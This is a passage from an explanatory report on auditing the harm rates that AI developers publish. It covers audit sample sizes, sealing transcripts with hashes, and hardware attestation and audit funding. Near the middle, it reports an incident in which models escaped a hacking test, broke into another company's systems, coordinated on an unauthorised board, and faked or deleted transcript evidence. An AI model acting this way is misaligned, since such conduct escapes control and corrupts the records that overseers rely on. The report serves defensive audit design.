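The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only three transcripts. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 300 is 0.21% to 2.89%, or about 41 to 573 missed transcripts. Adding the 200 known ones gives a harm rate between 1.2% and 3.9%. The published 1% is below this interval, so the audit shows that it was too low, but not by how much.

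A larger sample would narrow the interval:

| Safe-labelled transcripts reread | Found harmful | Estimated harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 2.0% | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.4% |

The right audit size depends on the claim being tested. If the developer had promised a harm rate below 1.5%, the smaller audit couldn't show whether it had kept the promise, but the larger one would show that it hadn't. Finding nothing in 300 transcripts would also be inconclusive, since by the rule of three the overall rate could still be nearly 2%.

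The outsider can also make mistakes. If one of the three transcripts were actually harmless, the estimate would fall to about 1.7%. A second person should therefore read every transcript on which the outsider and the judge disagree, without knowing who gave which label. They should also read some transcripts on which the outsider and the judge agree because, as with *DailySafe*, checking only disagreements would miss errors that both made.

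The developer shouldn't be able to predict which transcripts the outsider will read. The outsider should choose them only after the developer has handed over the register and can no longer change the transcripts unnoticed.

### Sealing the transcripts

A developer can make later changes detectable by sealing its transcripts with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A developer can seal a whole test in five steps:

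1. Save each raw transcript as soon as the run ends, before any software trims or reformats it for the grader.
2. Put the transcript into a standard format, because the same words with different spacing would have a different hash.
3. Calculate a hash for each transcript.
4. Join the hashes in pairs and calculate a new hash for each pair, then repeat with the new hashes until only one, called the root, is left. This structure is a Merkle tree.
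5. Send the root to an outsider, who records when it arrived.

For four transcripts, A to D, the calculation is

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

where H means "the hash of". If an outsider later wants to check transcript C, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The outsider recalculates the root and compares it with the one on file. For 20,000 transcripts, each check takes at most 15 extra hashes, or 480 bytes of data. The developer doesn't have to reveal any other transcripts, and the root itself reveals nothing about their contents.

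Another method is to link the records in a chain, with each record containing the hash of the one before it. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested software of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting records in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. That result is expected from the mathematics, so the software's speed is the more useful finding. Each record took about 22 millionths of a second, so 20,000 would take about half a second.

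Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could change a record and recalculate the whole hash chain. An outsider must therefore hold the final hash or the root. Brömme suggests recording it on a public blockchain, but a regulator or a timestamping service could also hold it if the developer can't alter that copy.

Sealing proves that a file hasn't changed since the outsider received the root, but not that the developer recorded the test honestly. A developer could run 25,000 tests, delete 5,000 with harmful results and seal the other 20,000, and the sealed files would pass every check. It could also seal transcripts after its software had dropped the tool calls.

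Two precautions make it harder for the developer to remove bad transcripts. It can submit a sealed list of planned runs before testing, so that any missing runs are noticeable. It can also send a new root every hour during the test, which leaves little time to read the transcripts and decide which to remove.

The tested model might also tamper with the records. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Software that records and seals transcripts should therefore run on a system that the tested model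 can't reach.

### Proving which model replied

An unaltered transcript may still come from the wrong model. A developer could test an unusually cautious version and release another, much as Meta submitted a customised version of Llama 4 to Chatbot Arena.

Some chips can help by providing a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. When software starts there, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can request this signed hash over the internet and compare it with the hash of the approved software, a process called remote attestation. The request includes a fresh random number so that the developer can't reuse an old response.

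*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for research grants. For each application, it would produce a signed record linking the original document, the text the AI model received, the model and rubric, and the resulting score. An evaluator could make similar records for harm labels. An auditor could then compare the original transcript with the text the judge received and easily spot missing tool calls like those in Xia and colleagues' pipeline. The system would also let auditors confirm which rubric the judge used, while keeping the rubric secret from anyone who might use it to game the grader.

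Bicakci also describes earlier work on "attestable audits", which run the safety test itself inside protected hardware. This lets outsiders check which model was tested and under what conditions. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to offer attestation for its public service too. This seems feasible, because Microsoft already has a service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions it has approved.

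Attestation doesn't show that a label is correct, and it requires trust in the chip manufacturer. It also still needs a register of all runs, because a developer could otherwise run an attested test ten times and show only the best result.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, and anyone can check it without seeing the model. Such proofs would remove the need to trust a manufacturer, but Bicakci considers them too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. An outsider could instead repeat a random sample of the prompts on the released model, which takes less computation. A much higher harm rate than in the original test would suggest that the developer had tested a different version or changed its safeguards. But models don't always reply the same way, so ordinary variation could hide a small difference.

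### Objections to outside audits

Some transcripts contain instructions for weapons or cyberattacks, and every extra reader increases the chance of a leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries handle sensitive files with secure reading rooms, staff vetting and temporary accounts that show people only what they need for their work. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict annual auditors' notes and require them to read files on company premises. The public doesn't need the dangerous text, and the number of runs, the labels and the hashes can be published without revealing any of it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly holds that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data and details of jailbreaks.

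Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing an audit of a harm rate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, warns that repeating a company's tests may require confidential techniques or infrastructure that the company can't share safely. But someone who regrades stored transcripts doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or what computers it used. Where the harm depends on the model's intent, an auditor may need some of that information and could read it under a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that an auditor who works for several developers accidentally carries ideas from one to another.

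Cost is a bigger obstacle to full replication than to regrading. The Frontier Model Forum says that comprehensive replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that assessors more often repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit. The smaller audit in the worked example needs no new runs. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all 500 would take one person about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks. Long agent transcripts could take an hour each, raising the total to 500 hours. Paying for that time would still be a small expense for a company that spends billions on AI, but a small developer might need a shared or subsidised auditor.

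The hardest objection to answer is that auditors may become too friendly with the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a separate body to audit the auditors. That body could regrade a few transcripts from every audit, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat remeasured pollution. However, its staff might also become too friendly with the auditors.

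The FRONTIER Act gives assessors mixed incentives. They have a reason to be strict because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had warned about the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But the bill also protects even careless assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

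### Who should pay for audits

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire and pay their own assessors. For the annual audit, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. A developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, defend the bill. They argue that the public knows about recent hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that a market for licensed assessors would build expertise outside the companies. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for such a system. This is a good argument for outside assessment, but it doesn't show that developers should choose the assessors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI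 Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection and notes that state proposals share the flaw. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five approved assessors, while a similar bill in California failed.

A shared fund would break the direct link between an assessor and the company it assesses. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Even the lowest contribution would pay for far more than the 83 hours of reading in the worked example. However, companies that contribute voluntarily could threaten to stop after a critical report. Koivula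 and Tlaie also want an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to provide the initial funding and convene the founding members, which could give developers influence over the rules from the start.

Governments could pay for audits from taxes or a compulsory levy, so a developer couldn't withdraw its money in protest. The UK AI Security Institute already runs its own tests at public expense. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise and capacity or could adapt quickly enough. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and want domestic companies to succeed.

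The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. In a separate article, it argues that insurers also want to reduce losses after selling a policy, as when car insurers offer safety training or monitor driving. These incentives give insurers an advantage over an assessor who earns the same fee whether or not the verdict is right. But insurers care about harms that lead to claims, and a model could deceive thousands of users without anyone suing.

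Insurers would also need a trustworthy source of harm rates. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. Insurance may therefore be more useful for encouraging developers to accept audits than for replacing audits.

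The evidence from Gujarat best supports a central fund that assigns auditors at random and pays for repeat checks. Governments could make contributions to the fund compulsory and leave the choice of auditors to a body outside their direct control. No one has tested such a fund for AI, and random assignment will do little until more than a few groups are qualified to audit.

### How much checking a harm rate needs

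Applying every requirement to every test would waste money, because developers run many tests just to compare drafts of a model. Charnock and colleagues match evaluators' access to the stakes in a similar way, with basic access for minor updates and the deepest access when a release depends on the results. The checks on a harm rate could increase as follows, with each row adding to the one above:

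| Use of the harm rate | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Comparing drafts inside the company | Complete register, exclusion rules fixed in advance and saved transcripts |
| Publishing a rate for an ordinary product | Sealed and masked transcripts, a judge from another family that an outsider chooses, published error rates, and an outside audit sample that includes safe labels |
| Deciding whether to release a model that could cause serious harm, or showing that it meets a legal limit | Assessor assigned and paid by a central fund, proof of which model replied, a sample large enough to test the limit, some tests run by the assessor, and a right to publish without the developer's approval |

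For an ordinary product, the developer could still pay for the audit, as long as the auditor can publish its disagreement and disclose any redactions. For the most serious uses, the auditor needs to run some of the tests itself, because regrading transcripts cannot show how the model would have handled prompts that the developer left out. Catastrophic but extremely rare harm will probably not appear even in a sample of several thousand transcripts, so the auditor would also have to test the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards directly.

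If a developer can do only some of these checks, it should start with the register and the raw transcripts, because an outsider can mask and regrade stored transcripts months later but can't recover runs the developer never recorded.
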